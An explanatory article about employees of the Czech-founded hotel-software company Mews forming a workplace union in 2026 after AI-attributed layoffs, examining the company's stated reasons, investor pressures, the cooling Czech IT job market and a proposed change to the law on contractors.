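# The union at Mews: Czech technology workers organise after AI-related layoffs

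## What happened at Mews in 2026?

On 26 October 2026 the ICT Union, a Czech trade union for information and communication technology workers, announced that employees of the hotel-software company Mews had formed a workplace union in Czechia. A workplace union is the branch of a trade union that represents one employer's staff. In July Mews had said it would cut 15% of its staff worldwide, and its founder, Richard Valtr, had given artificial intelligence as the reason. The employees who organised want a collective agreement, a binding contract between a union and an employer on pay, benefits and working conditions. They also want to be heard before the company makes decisions about its staff.

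### The company

Mews started in 2012. Contrary Research, the research arm of an American venture-capital firm, traces it to an idea for an iPad app that would let receptionists check guests in away from the desk. When Valtr took the idea to the software company Oracle, he found that it was nearly impossible to connect anything new to hotels' existing systems. Mews therefore built its own system and first tested it in a hotel after four months. The company had no outside investors until 2016, when it raised its first small round.

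Today Mews sells hotels cloud software that handles reservations, check-in and guests' requests. It markets the software as one system that replaces many. Chief executive Matthijs Welle said in PhocusWire's *CEO Spotlight* that hoteliers "want only one vendor". Mews (2026) said in a press release of 16 July that 15,000 properties use its software. The company has grown partly through fourteen acquisitions, and it recently obtained a payment licence in the European Union. At the start of 2026 investors put in another $300 million, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That made Mews the most valuable Czech start-up, according to Brejlová's report *Jednorožec Mews propouští* for the Czech technology news site Lupa.cz.

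Sources differ on whether Mews is a Czech start-up. Dutch newspapers call it an Amsterdam company, and Mews sends its press releases from there. Czech journalists point to Valtr, who was born in Brno, and to the Prague offices, which Charvát (2026) described as the heart of the company in *Ze tří pozic je dnes jedna*, an interview for the business daily Hospodářské noviny. Valtr had flown in on the morning of the interview and left for New York that afternoon. The new union covers only employees in Czechia, so a decision that Mews takes for the whole group affects many employees the union cannot represent.

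Reports also differ on who runs the company. Lee (2026) calls Valtr "founder and CEO" in *Mews Cuts 15% of Staff, Points to AI in Broad Restructuring*, an article for the travel-industry site Skift. But Contrary Research reports that Welle took over as chief executive in January 2017, and most other coverage of the cuts also gives him that title. Valtr is the founder and the company's main public voice on the layoffs.

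### The cuts of 7 July

Valtr announced the cuts on LinkedIn on the morning of Tuesday 7 July, and Welle shared the same post. A spokesperson told Hotel Dive, an American trade publication, that Mews had informed the affected employees that day. Hotel Dive described the cuts as the company's largest restructuring since the pandemic. Valtr wrote that the business was growing fast and that he wanted to act before circumstances forced him to. Mews was still recruiting that week, with 36 open positions listed on its website.

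Mews has described the affected jobs only in broad terms. Josef Starýchfojtů, who heads product and technology at the company, told Brejlová that the changes touched every team and region but largely spared customer-facing staff. Adam Vesecký gave a more specific account on LinkedIn and, according to e15's *Český hotelový jednorožec Mews propouští*, had access to an internal company document. He wrote that the cuts fell mainly on managers and some senior developers, that at least one staff engineer (a rank above senior) had left, and that Mews had dissolved its community-management team. This is one person's reading of a document that Mews has not published. It fits what Starýchfojtů said about customer-facing jobs, and if it is right, experienced programmers had as much reason to worry as juniors.

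Reports differ on how many people lost their jobs. Brejlová and Hotel Dive both give 15% of a workforce of about 1,350, or roughly 200 people. NL Times' *Amsterdam tech company Mews cuts 15 percent of jobs to drive AI* (2026) gives about 170. That article follows, nearly point for point, a report by the Dutch news agency ANP, which Nieuws.nl published earlier the same evening as *Mews schrapt 15% banen door AI-focus* (2026), so the two Dutch reports are effectively one source. But the trade site PhocusWire also reported about 170 roles.

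The two figures cannot describe the same workforce. If 170 people are 15% of the staff, Mews had about 1,130 employees; if it had 1,350, then 170 is under 13%. The higher figure is better sourced, because Starýchfojtů confirmed the numbers to Lupa.cz on the record, while none of the reports that give 170 attributes it to anyone. The lower figure may be a correct count that excludes some workers, such as contractors or the staff of recently acquired firms, but nobody at Mews has said so, and e15 noted on 8 July that the company had given no exact number. "About 200" is the safer figure, though 170 remains unexplained.

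### The union of 26 October

The ICT Union published a short announcement on its *Statements* page. It congratulated the employees on organising, called Czechia "one of Mews' biggest employee bases" and promised support in "maintaining their working conditions and benefits". Maintaining conditions is a modest aim for a new union, and suggests that the employees think they have good jobs and want to keep them that way.

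Three days later, on 29 October, Lupa.cz reported the news in more detail. Sedlák wrote in *Zaměstnanci českého jednorožce založili odbory* that the union had come into being shortly after Mews announced the layoffs. The public announcements of the layoffs and the union were 111 days apart, or nearly four months. The employees may have founded the union some time before the ICT Union announced it, which would make "shortly" more accurate. They may equally have begun to organise before July. When employees of the IT-services company Infosys formed their own branch of the ICT Union in 2024, one of their representatives said they had worked on it for a long time. No one has published a founding date for the Mews union or an account of how it began, so the layoffs may have led to its creation, but the order of events does not prove that they did.

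The union's aims, as Sedlák lists them, are to:

- negotiate a binding collective agreement;
- share experiences, concerns and ideas with management;
- build a supportive community across teams, especially in times of change;
- communicate with colleagues abroad;
- make sure that the union has its say before the company takes decisions that concern people;
- receive information about layoffs, reorganisations and changes in working conditions, and have the chance to comment on them.

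Only the collective agreement would give employees new rights that they could enforce. The last two aims overlap with consultation. Czech law already requires employers to discuss certain steps with employee representatives, though the representatives have no veto. The union can build a community and keep in touch with colleagues abroad without anything from Mews, and the contact abroad makes sense because Mews decides on cuts for all its countries at once.

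The union does not ask Mews to rehire anyone, specify an amount for pay or severance, or mention AI. Sedlák's headline links the union to layoffs caused by AI, but the union's aims would apply equally to a reorganisation with any other cause.

The employees also told Lupa.cz that their union operates and raises money independently of the employer, which gives them a safe space to talk openly about what troubles them. Valtr replied that people at Mews had always been able to speak up, and that the company had written this into its principles and kept to it. He said he knew that some colleagues in Czechia had founded a union, believed it would lead to better understanding and cooperation, and looked forward to their "thoughtful proposals" for improving Mews.

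For a first response from management, Valtr's is friendly but non-committal. He welcomes proposals, which any employee can make, but in the remarks Sedlák quotes he does not mention a collective agreement or say whether Mews will negotiate one. The exchange also shows an implicit disagreement about whether employees could already speak freely. If they always could, they had little need for a safe space that the employer does not pay for, yet some of them evidently thought they needed one.

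### The organisation behind it

The employees at Mews could organise through an existing union, the ICT Union. Call-centre and IT workers set it up in the summer of 2021 to deal with working conditions during the Covid-19 pandemic, and its first collective action was a petition for better arrangements for working from home. It is a sectoral union, so people join as workers in an industry rather than as employees of a particular firm. Members can therefore move between software companies without losing their membership, which is useful in a trade where people change jobs often.

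It defines that trade broadly. Programmers, testers, designers, help-desk technicians, call-centre operators, freelancers, interns and students can join, as can anyone in any position at a company that provides IT services. Including freelancers matters because some people in the industry are self-employed contractors who invoice a company instead of being employed by it. The announcement about Mews mentions only employees.

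The ICT Union belongs to OSPPP, a federation that represents workers in banking and insurance. According to its *FAQ*, the ICT Union joined to become part of the existing labour movement. OSPPP provides legal and other help, and links the ICT Union to UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions. Members can form workplace unions within the ICT Union with colleagues at their own companies, and the ICT Union's *How to participate?* page offers them legal support and advice on doing so. Individual members can also get free advice and representation from a union lawyer.

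Membership fees follow the same structure, which bears on the Mews employees' claim to independence. Members pay their fees to the ICT Union. Anyone who earns at least 48,860 crowns a month before tax pays at least 340 crowns a month, about $16, and nobody has to pay more than 680. According to the ICT Union's guide for employees of the software company Red Hat, 20% of the fee goes to OSPPP, the ICT Union keeps 40%, and the workplace union can spend the remaining 40%. If the same split applies at Mews, the local branch can spend 136 crowns of each 340-crown fee. A hundred members paying that fee would give it 13,600 crowns a month, or about $650.

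That is enough for leaflets and a room but not for a lawyer or an organiser, which the ICT Union pays for from its own share. The claim to independence from Mews is credible, since none of this money comes from the employer, but a small branch will depend heavily on the ICT Union.

Mews was the ICT Union's ninth workplace. Sedlák names the other eight: the software companies SUSE, Microsoft, Red Hat and Vendavo, the IT-services firms Infosys and DHL ITS, the translation and localisation company Moravia IT, and the travel company Expedia. Most are the Czech arms of large foreign groups. Mews, by contrast, is a start-up with a Czech founder, which helps to explain why a union there made national news. The union had been adding branches slowly. It announced Expedia in April 2024, Infosys that November, DHL ITS in June 2025 and SUSE in April 2026.

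### Since the announcement

The ICT Union announced its next branch thirteen days later, on 8 November, at Pipedrive, a maker of sales software that had just begun its own layoffs. The following day Hospodářské noviny ran an article on the trend, *Chcete lepší důkaz paniky mezi ajťáky kvůli AI?* ("Do you want better proof of AI panic among IT workers?") (Vlková 2026). Vlková wrote that the Mews employees wanted to negotiate with management and that, according to the newspaper's information, others would follow, though she did not name them in that passage. She put the number of technology firms in Czechia with unions at nine, with Mews the newest. That matches Sedlák's figure for the ICT Union alone and leaves out Pipedrive, which would make ten.

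Neither the Mews union nor the company has said how many members the union has. The ICT Union does not tell employers who belongs, and on its page for Microsoft employees it promises to keep membership secret from other members too. This protects individuals but would not prevent the union from publishing a total. However, a new branch has an obvious reason not to publish one, because a small number would weaken its bargaining position before talks had started.

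Mews has not published how many people it employs in Czechia or how many of those it dismissed worked there. In July, a spokesperson told the Dutch press only that the reorganisation affected all teams and countries. If the cuts were spread evenly, Mews dismissed 15% of its Czech staff, but nothing shows that they were. An employer in Czechia takes on extra legal duties once its dismissals within 30 days reach a set threshold. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the July cuts triggered those duties, or whether the union now represents most of the Czech workforce or a small part of it.

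Neither side had announced the start of bargaining by 9 November, but it would be very early to expect that after two weeks. The ICT Union's branch at Microsoft drafted its agreement in 2025, gave it to the company at the end of that year and did not announce a signed contract until August 2026.

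## Why did Mews cut jobs while its business was growing?

Mews says AI lets one person do work the company used to divide among several, so some jobs are no longer needed however well the business is doing. Starýchfojtů, the head of product and technology, told Brejlová that the decision was proactive and not a reaction to financial pressure. This account fits most of what is known about the jobs Mews cut. It explains less well why Mews cut jobs at all, because a growing company can also use more productive employees to build more.

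The growth figures do not show whether Mews makes a profit. In its January funding announcement, Mews (2026) reported that gross profit from software subscriptions had risen by 55% in 2025. Gross profit is sales minus the direct costs of providing a service, such as running the servers. It does not subtract most of what a software company spends on developers, managers and salespeople. In *Backing the Future of Hospitality*, EQT Growth partner Kirk Lepke put gross revenue for the year at more than $350 million, which may include payment fees that Mews passes on to banks and card companies.

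### From handovers to product builders

For years Mews organised its work by function, and specialists passed projects to one another. Valtr told Lee that with AI, one employee or team can take a project from start to finish without handovers between design, product management and engineering. AI also takes over routine tasks such as fixing bugs. He said the cuts were made because roles had become obsolete, not because of anyone's performance. In his LinkedIn post, which Hotel Dive quoted, he called those leaving "exceptional stewards of growth".

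Four months later he told Charvát more bluntly that Mews, which has the slogan "Everyone is a Builder", no longer needs people who only prepare work for others. Such employees used to put together background material or do one part of a task. The interview's headline gives his conclusion as three positions turning into one.

An invented example shows what changes. Suppose hotels ask Mews for a way to sell guests a late check-out on their phones. Under the old arrangement, the request might travel like this:

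1. A product manager collects the hotels' requests, decides what the feature should do and writes a specification.
2. A designer turns the specification into screens, and the two meet to settle what they disagree on.
3. Engineers fit the work into their schedule and start coding. They discover that the specification ignores group bookings and send the question back.
4. The product manager decides, the designer changes a screen, and the engineers finish the code. A tester then finds two bugs, and the engineers fix them.

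Under the new arrangement, one employee reads the requests and gets a working version from an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The employee tries that version, notices the problem with group bookings, decides what should happen and has the agent change the screens and the code. A colleague checks the result before release.

AI writes code faster at Mews, but much of the time saved comes from less waiting and explaining. Welle, the chief executive, stressed this in his interview with PhocusWire, saying that employees wanted to do exciting things with AI but often got stuck because "we need to have a meeting about it", and decisions slowed down. The reorganisation therefore created a new role, the product builder, for people who develop products in-house more quickly and cheaply.

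People who arranged handovers lose that work when the handovers disappear, which fits e15's account that the cuts fell mainly on managers. It is harder to explain why senior developers also left, since one would expect them to be able to build a feature alone. Some may have spent most of their time dividing up and reviewing other people's work. Senior developers are also expensive to employ. Mews has not said which of these considerations mattered.

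"Three positions into one" also cannot describe the whole company. If Mews had kept one job in three wherever it made cuts, the 15% reduction would have come entirely from teams with less than a quarter of the staff, but Mews says the cuts touched every team. The ratio must therefore apply to only a small set of jobs, or Mews must have given many of the people in those jobs new work.

### Six months of preparation

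Mews had been pushing its staff to use AI for at least six months before July, according to Lee. It trained them, expected them to build their own AI agents and treated skill with AI as a basic requirement, like knowing Excel. The newsletter of the travel-industry site Skift (2026) remarked that the tool everyone was told to learn was now leading to job cuts.

In Skift's *The Hidden Constraint Holding Back AI in Travel*, an interview ahead of a conference on 3 June, Valtr said he had been surprised by how much of the work of adopting AI was cultural rather than technical. He said early adopters moved fast, and the main effort went into showing sceptics and latecomers its value. Mews has not said whether an employee's readiness to use AI affected who stayed. If it did, the distinction between obsolete roles and individual performance would be less clear than Valtr suggests.

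Valtr told Charvát that 2026 was the first year in which AI had really begun to work. By that account, Mews had seen good results for at most six months when it cut about 200 jobs, which is a short trial. It has published no measurements from that period, such as how much faster its teams released new features. Valtr argued against waiting because the market might soon change irreversibly. The decision therefore rests partly on a forecast, which may be right even if Mews could not show that in July.

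### Selling hotel work as well as software

Mews also wants to change what it sells, in what Lee describes as a move from selling software towards becoming a service provider. In the public letter that Valtr and Welle shared, Valtr wrote that for every dollar a hotel spends on software, it spends many times more on professional services, such as finance, revenue management (setting room prices to match demand), communication with guests, purchasing and operations. He added that hotels do not always get a satisfactory return on this spending, and argued that AI can now do much of the "execution layer" of the work more profitably.

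With ordinary software, for example, a hotel employee studies the forecasts and sets room prices. If Mews sold pricing as a service, its AI could set prices within limits chosen by the hotel, and the hotel would pay Mews for work that it now pays an employee or consultant to do. On Valtr's figures, the market for this kind of work is several times larger than the market for hotel software, which gives Mews a reason to reorganise even while its existing business grows.

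Guest Messaging and Automations, which Mews launched on 1 October, is a small step in this direction. Mews (2026) says a hotel's general manager can use it to set the workflow, so that front-desk staff can "get back to hosting". The hotel still has to buy the software and decide how to use it, so the product is closer to automation than to a service that Mews performs.

The plan helps explain why the cuts largely spared employees who deal with customers. To run part of a hotel's business, Mews needs the hotel's trust and staff who know how hotels work. Valtr linked the plan to the cuts by saying that Mews must become "AI-native", or organised around AI, before it can help hotels do the same. But Mews could have reorganised and pursued the plan without cutting jobs.

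Starýchfojtů came closer to a reason when he said that an AI-native organisation needs different skills and real investment in infrastructure. A need for different skills could explain why a company dismisses some people and hires others, but Mews had 36 openings that week, fewer than one for every five jobs it cut. If those openings were typical of its plans, the company was shrinking as well as changing its mix of skills.

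In the interview before the June conference, Valtr called it a misconception that AI in hospitality means fewer people. He predicted that guests' AI agents will make far more requests and that hotels will need staff with time to respond. Cheaper software development could similarly lead hotels to ask for more software, and Mews would then want more people to build it, but for now the company has judged that it needs fewer people overall.

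### Overlap after fourteen acquisitions

Sedlák wrote that the layoffs were "officially" due to AI, which allows for other causes. Acquisitions are an obvious possibility, because merged companies often have two teams doing the same job.

Welle told PhocusWire that Mews buys some companies whose products it builds into its own software, and others whose property management systems it shuts down over time. Hotels use these systems to handle rooms and bookings, and once they have moved to Mews's system, nobody needs to maintain the old one. The group may also have more finance staff, salespeople and managers than it needs. PhocusWire lists Clarity Hospitality Software Solutions among Mews's recent purchases. Clarity makes property and event management software and joined Mews in 2025, early enough that the July cuts could have included some overlapping jobs.

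Mews's acquisitions can make jobs redundant without AI, but there is no evidence that they did so in July. Nobody at the company has given overlapping jobs as a reason, and Mews has not published how many of the dismissed employees came from firms it had bought. A cut concentrated on managers would fit this explanation about as well as it fits Valtr's.

### What investors wanted

Welle says the layoffs and the January funding are unrelated. That is plausible in one sense, because Mews probably didn't need the savings to pay its immediate bills. Tech.eu's *Mews raises $300M to accelerate AI-powered hospitality operations* (2026) notes that the company had also raised $75 million in March 2025, which brought the total to $375 million in less than a year. If each of the 200 jobs cost $100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cuts would save $20 million a year, or one-fifteenth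 of the January round. Sedlák notes, however, that Mews also uses the money it raises to buy competitors.

The $20 million is almost 6% of the gross revenue that Lepke reported, enough to turn a modest loss into a profit. At least one of Mews's shareholders cared about profitability. The Swedish investment company Kinnevik (2025) wrote of an "ongoing shift from growth to profitability in our core companies". Kinnevik (2026) reported that its larger holdings increased sales by an average of 28% in the first half of 2026, while their average operating margin before depreciation improved by four percentage points to minus 6%. These are averages across several companies, and Mews may be well above or below them. Kinnevik's interest in profitability also doesn't show that it asked for layoffs.

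The evidence that investors wanted a reorganisation around AI is firmer. Mews said in January that the money would help it build products faster, and Lepke named "an AI-driven roadmap and organization" as one of three reasons for investing. He did not mention job cuts, but the investors had funded the change that Mews later gave as its reason for the layoffs. Welle may be right that the funding did not cause the cuts, but it is too strong to call the two "unrelated".

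### AI and the price of software

AI may also reduce what software companies can charge. If code takes much less work to write, competitors can copy a product sooner and customers can build parts of it themselves. Investors who expect this will pay less for software companies' shares.

Kinnevik, one of Mews's owners, reported in its *Interim Report Q1 2026* (2026) that the net value of its assets fell by 22% in the first three months of the year. It partly attributed the fall to AI and the wider economy, which had pushed down the valuations of listed companies similar to those it owns. Investors often value unlisted companies such as Mews by comparing them with listed ones, so a fall on the stock market can lower the valuation of a company whose own sales are rising. The pressure had eased a little before the cuts. Kinnevik's *Interim Report Q2 2026* (2026) shows that its net asset value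 rose by about 6% between the end of March and the end of June. Kinnevik's totals also include many businesses unlike Mews.

No published figure shows that hotels have been paying Mews less, or that its valuation has fallen since January. The best evidence from inside the company is Welle's remark that products Mews would once have paid millions for are no longer worth buying, because its own people can make them quickly. A competitor could reason the same way about some of Mews's products, though a complete system that handles a hotel's bookings and payments would be much harder to replace.

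Mews therefore had reason to expect pressure on its prices, even if it had not yet felt any. This would be compatible with Starýchfojtů's statement, since a company can act "proactively" because it fears what AI will do to its business. Valtr's wish not to wait seems to reflect that fear.

Atlassian (2026) was more open about money when it said in March that it was cutting about 1,600 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and strengthen its finances. Starýchfojtů also mentioned the investment AI requires, but in his remarks to Lupa.cz he did not say that wage savings would pay for it. The translation company DeepL gave reasons closer to those of Mews. Eurofound's *DeepL, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026) records that the company cut about a quarter of its jobs in May and moved to smaller, autonomous teams with less hierarchy.

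### Figures that would settle the question

Mews could test most of these explanations with information it already has. The table shows what each figure would look like if AI had made the jobs unnecessary, and what would suggest that another cause mattered more.

| Figure | AI made the jobs unnecessary | Another cause mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished jobs, by task and by original employer | Mostly jobs that coordinated or prepared work, in old and newly bought teams alike | Mostly duplicate jobs, or staff of acquired companies |
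| Time from a hotel's request to a released feature | Already falling before July in teams that used AI heavily | Little change before July |
| Profit targets agreed with investors | Mews could have met them without the cuts | Mews could meet them only with a smaller wage bill |
| Average price per hotel, and customers lost | Stable in the months before July | Prices falling or more hotels leaving |
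| Hiring in the year after the cuts | Mainly new roles, such as product builders | The old roles return under new titles or in cheaper countries |

The list of abolished jobs would be the most useful, because it could show which cuts resulted from overlap after acquisitions and which from AI. The profit targets would be harder to interpret, because managers may believe that AI has made a job unnecessary and still time the cut to satisfy investors who want lower costs.

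## Why are well-paid Czech programmers forming unions?

Employees who have founded unions at Czech technology companies mostly cite layoffs, fair treatment and a wish to keep good conditions. They rarely mention AI, but it probably still matters, because programmers could once leave for another well-paid job when their employer made a bad decision, and companies that use AI are now hiring fewer of them.

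### The claim of panic

Hospodářské noviny emphasised AI more. The headline of its 9 November article cited the new unions, founded by "generously paid" programmers, as proof of panic. Vlková wrote that before the pandemic, IT jobs guaranteed an above-average income and a reputation for being indispensable. She said AI has since replaced some workers, while others are getting used to managing AI agents. She described the Mews union as a reaction to layoffs.

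This is plausible, but in its headline the newspaper treats the unions as evidence of the same feeling it uses to explain them. People also form unions over pay, working hours or bad managers. A survey of union members that listed AI, layoffs and pay as separate reasons for joining would be better evidence. Unions forming at companies that use AI heavily but have cut no jobs would also support the newspaper's case.

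Outsiders can't separate the two fears at Mews, because the company gave AI as the reason for the cuts. A programmer there may doubt that AI can do the job but still worry that management believes it can.

There are also too few unions to suggest panic. The analytics project Alister, run by the Czech investment fund Miton, tracks 320 companies in Czechia with at least 30 developers. Even if all ten of the ICT Union's workplaces were among them, they would make up about 3%.

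### What surveys show about fear of AI

No Czech survey appears to have specifically asked IT workers whether they fear AI. Katrňáková and Marek (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' public-opinion centre, asked the general public in spring 2026 about the risks of AI for humanity. The most common answer, from 30% of respondents, was that people would think less critically, grow lazy and depend on AI. The trade-union confederation ASO surveyed workers about AI, but 63% of its respondents were in the public sector and only 5% were under 30, so its sample looks little like the staff of a software company.

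Surveys in two nearby countries have asked IT workers about AI. The Village Україна's *Більшість айтівців вважають, що ШІ не вплине радикально на їхню роль* (2026) reports that 59% of the 14,631 IT workers surveyed by the Ukrainian IT site DOU thought their role would remain important. Developers and designers worried most. Poland Insight's *Polish IT Workers Fear AI* (2026) reports that one in four IT workers in Poland feared that AI could take over their duties. Respondents there also named economic uncertainty and foreign competition among the three biggest threats to their profession.

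If Czech programmers feel roughly the same, most are not worried about AI, but a sizeable minority is. That minority is large enough to start a union, which needs only a few determined people at each company.

### A frozen job market

Czech companies were short of IT staff only a few years ago. In Hospodářské noviny's *Práce v IT* (2022), Jiří Zouhar of the outsourcing company Ness Czech said the shortage was leading firms to bring in outside specialists. By May 2024 the hosting company ČMIS was receiving more applications from IT specialists, and more of them were approaching it directly, its director told Hospodářské noviny's *Práce v IT* (2024). That is one company's experience, but it came two years before 2026, which Valtr called the first year in which AI had really begun to work, so the shortage may have begun to ease for reasons other than AI.

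The most detailed recent figures come from Alister, and Brejlová's *Firmy v Česku už kvůli AI nenabírají, nebo rovnou propouštějí* reported them in November. Nine in ten larger Czech technology companies did not expand their developer teams in 2025. Nearly a third shrank, replacing fewer than 70% of the IT staff who left. Yet only 14 of the 320 companies had a wave of departures in a single month. At the others that shrank, people left voluntarily and the company did not replace them. Markéta Pařízek, who built Alister, said there was no big wave of layoffs, but headcount had frozen.

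Employees may not notice a hiring freeze until they look for another job, because nobody is dismissed. Alister tracks whether people who leave a job list a new employer on their online profile within three months. Those who left in 2025 did so 8% less often than the average for 2018 and 2019. Alister's database covers about 220,000 people in the Czech technology sector, including product and project managers. The measure is rough, since some people update their profiles late, and it is not an unemployment rate. It suggests that finding a new job has become harder, but not that the job market has collapsed.

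AI accounts for at least some of the freeze. The Czech association of software agencies, ASWA, asked eleven member companies how AI had affected the size of their teams. Some had cut jobs because AI had taken over the work. These cuts totalled 13 full-time jobs, mostly held by juniors and less experienced developers. Others were deliberately leaving posts empty that they would once have filled. Eleven agencies are too few to represent the whole industry, and AI can also lead companies to hire. Sedlák reports in *Firmy v Česku propouští kvůli AI* that the Prague trading-technology company FTMO plans to hire hundreds of people thanks to AI.

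#### How many people apply for each job?

The number of applicants per post rose from 13 to 32, according to *Ze 13 zájemců na jednu pozici je nyní 32* (Mareš, 2026) in Hospodářské noviny. The article draws on the newspaper's poll of people who run leading Czech technology companies, so the numbers are best read as the experience of some of those companies rather than an average for the IT market.

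The job portal StartupJobs recorded a much smaller rise, from 16.6 applicants per advert in 2024 to 18.08 in 2025. Its figures cover every field, from marketing to administration. In August 2025 the portal dropped its basic advertising package, which reduced the number of adverts and, by its own account, raised the number of applicants for each. Development accounted for 27.9% of new adverts and 30.3% of applicants, so a developer job attracted about 9% more applicants than the average job on the site.

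These numbers are not unusual for Czechia. Alma Career's *Zaměstnavatelé poptávali 105 tisíc pracovních míst* (2025) counted more than two million replies to 104,950 advertised jobs in the first quarter of 2025, or at least 19 for each. Alma Career's *Trh práce v roce 2025* reports that over the whole year, employers across the Czech market advertised fewer jobs and received more replies. IT workers are becoming less of an exception to the ordinary job market.

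The change can be severe for juniors. In *Pohledem juniora v IT*, one front-end developer told Brejlová that she had sent 59 applications since the end of July. Seventeen companies never answered, and about 14% invited her to an interview. Alexander Bruna, who co-wrote a book about working with AI, told students at a careers event in Prague in mid-November that AI agents were their competition.

#### What well-paid employees can lose

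People already in senior jobs are still paid well. In autumn 2025 StartupJobs surveyed almost 1,800 people, most of whom had work. The table gives their average monthly pay in crowns, converted to a full-time equivalent.

| Field | Junior | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Development | 39,143 | 63,697 | 104,625 |
| Marketing | 33,138 | 40,930 | 62,410 |
| Administration | 30,313 | 37,724 | 49,422 |

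Senior developers would on average accept a new job for 100,206 crowns, about 4% less than they earned. Senior salespeople would accept 8% less, so any anxiety this reflects has little to do with programming.

High pay can be a reason to join a union once jobs are harder to find. A senior developer on average pay who has to take a mid-level job loses about 41,000 crowns (nearly $2,000) a month. The ICT Union's fees, capped at 680 crowns a month, are cheap insurance if the union can prevent even a few dismissals or win better severance pay.

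### Reasons the founders gave

The ICT Union has announced six new workplace unions since April 2024. Its announcements, and the employees' remarks to Lupa.cz in the case of Mews, give these reasons:

| Company | Announced | Stated reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia | April 2024 | Recent layoffs and a wish for fair treatment | An organiser working with the employees |
| Infosys | November 2024 | Better working conditions | The ICT Union |
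| DHL ITS | June 2025 | Protection against discrimination, unbalanced working hours and constant change | Employees |
| SUSE | April 2026 | Keeping good conditions and having a say in decisions | The workplace union's committee |
| Mews | October 2026 | A collective agreement and a say before decisions about staff | Employees |
| Pipedrive | November 2026 | Global layoffs that also affected the Czech branch | The ICT Union |

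Layoffs are the clearest motive at Expedia and Pipedrive. The Expedia organiser said in the ICT Union's announcement (2024) that recent layoffs had "left a bitter taste" in employees' mouths. At Infosys, an employee representative described long preparation in ICT Union's *Infosys workers announced union in their workplace* (2024), so a sudden scare is unlikely to have prompted the union.

The DHL ITS employees raised older complaints. In a declaration published by the ICT Union (2025), they called unions a safeguard for people who should not be "just tools for profit". They had begun monthly meetings with management by the time they announced the union.

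The SUSE employees' reasons come closest to the worry that Hospodářské noviny describes. They organised before the company's later layoffs, and their committee wrote in ICT Union's *SUSE workers announced union in their workplace* (2026) that "good conditions do not maintain themselves" and mentioned an "uncertain future". AI may be part of that uncertainty, but the committee did not mention it, and neither did the founders at Expedia, Infosys or DHL ITS.

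These public statements were written partly to recruit colleagues and to avoid provoking the employer, so they may leave out some of the employees' fears. Unions have also been announced more often recently, with three of the six announced in 2026 and two of those within a fortnight. Sedlák writes that the recent layoffs in Czechia are sometimes linked to the founding of unions, which fits that timing but doesn't show how many of the founders fear AI itself.

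#### Pay secrecy and other old complaints

Some of the ICT Union's causes predate the current worry about AI. It began campaigning for pay transparency in August 2023. In June 2026 it criticised Czechia's delay in adopting EU rules on it, and complained that applicants often learn only at the end of a long recruitment process that the salary is far too low. The union put the gender pay gap at 28.4% in the ICT sector, compared with 18.5% nationally.

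The complaint about secrecy has some basis. Only about 35% of the adverts on StartupJobs in 2025 stated the pay, and 27.5% of the people StartupJobs surveyed said they never answer an advert that leaves it out. It is harder for employees to ask for more without knowing what their colleagues earn. A union can collect that information, which employees would need even without AI.

The union has also seen job losses that AI did not cause. When Monster's American parent company became insolvent in summer 2025, employees at its Czech branch risked losing their jobs, final wages and severance pay. The trade union there held meetings to explain their options.

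#### The union's own argument about AI

The ICT Union's leaders have been more direct about AI than the founders of its branches. On May Day 2025 they called it a "qualitatively different challenge" from those that earlier labour movements faced. The union's *ICT worker declaration* argues that programmers have had bargaining power because their skills were rare and in demand, and calls this "a false comfort". According to the union, more people now receive a technical education and generative AI makes the trade easier to enter. It argues that both push down the price of programmers' work, so programmers need another source of power and should organise.

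The declaration describes a gradual loss of bargaining power rather than the sudden loss of a job to an AI agent. It states that IT workers do not want to hold back progress, only to influence its direction and be paid fairly for their part in it. On this view, AI gives programmers a reason to organise even at companies that never dismiss anyone because of it.

### Why programmers rarely joined unions before

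For years, programmers who disliked their employer could leave, often for higher pay, and changing jobs took less effort than persuading colleagues to negotiate together. Those most able to win concessions could also leave most easily. When changing jobs becomes harder, staying and bargaining becomes more attractive.

Barbora Müllerová, who chairs the ICT Union, adds two practical obstacles. IT workers are often scattered, and many have never met their colleagues in person (Müllerová, 2026, *Microsoft ukázal, že kolektivní vyjednávání funguje všude*). The industry also has no tradition of unions. Organisers therefore rely on individual conversations to find out what troubles each person and who has colleagues' trust.

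However, Müllerová doubts that IT is a special case. She cites an American trade unionist who observed that people nearly always think their own workplace is uniquely unsuited to a union. Some blame high staff turnover, while others complain that everyone has been there for years and nobody wants change. Her union benefits if readers accept this argument, but the agreement at Microsoft shows that the obstacles in IT can be overcome.

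Unions are not especially strong in the rest of the Czech economy either. The largest confederation, ČMKOS, has about 250,000 members, and its unions bargain for almost 1.5 million employees, roughly a third of the total, according to Domácí Politika's *Všech 31 odborových svazů hrozí protesty kvůli švarcsystému* (2026). By these figures, its membership equals about 6% of all employees, though total union membership is higher because there are other confederations. Unions bargain for many more people than their members because a Czech collective agreement also covers employees who have not joined. A small branch at a technology company can therefore affect everyone employed there, though not the company's contractors.

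### The dispute over contractors

Contracting is another reason unions have been weak in IT, and a disputed proposal to change Czech law could make contracting more common. The proposal concerns the definition of "dependent work" (*závislá práce*), which a person may normally do only as an employee. Some companies illegally use contractors for such work, an arrangement known in Czechia as the *švarcsystém*.

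Contractors are cheaper for the company and easier to dismiss. Some workers also like the arrangement because it reduces taxes and contributions. ČMKOS estimates that the state receives about 240,000 crowns a year less per contractor than per employee, a saving the company and the worker can share. In the StartupJobs survey, which was not limited to programmers, 37.1% preferred contracting and 62.9% employment. Companies advertised nearly as many freelance jobs on the portal as full-time employee positions.

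#### What the new definition would change

Current law gives dependent work four defining features: the worker is subordinate to the employer, acts in its name, follows its instructions and does the work in person. Kyzlinkova notes that, among other conditions, the employer must pay for the work and bear the costs and responsibility, and that the Supreme Administrative Court has added that the work must be lasting and continuous.

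The labour ministry under Aleš Juchelka wants to define subordination more narrowly. According to Domácí Politika's *Odbory ajťáků varují, že práce na IČO přestane být volbou* (2026), a worker would count as subordinate only if the employer organised the work, checked it, gave instructions and set the working hours.

Under the new definition, a company could argue that a programmer who chooses her own hours is not an employee, even if she works for it full-time and its manager assigns and checks her tasks. Flexible hours were the second most popular benefit in the StartupJobs survey, so many programmers might lose their legal protection because of something they value.

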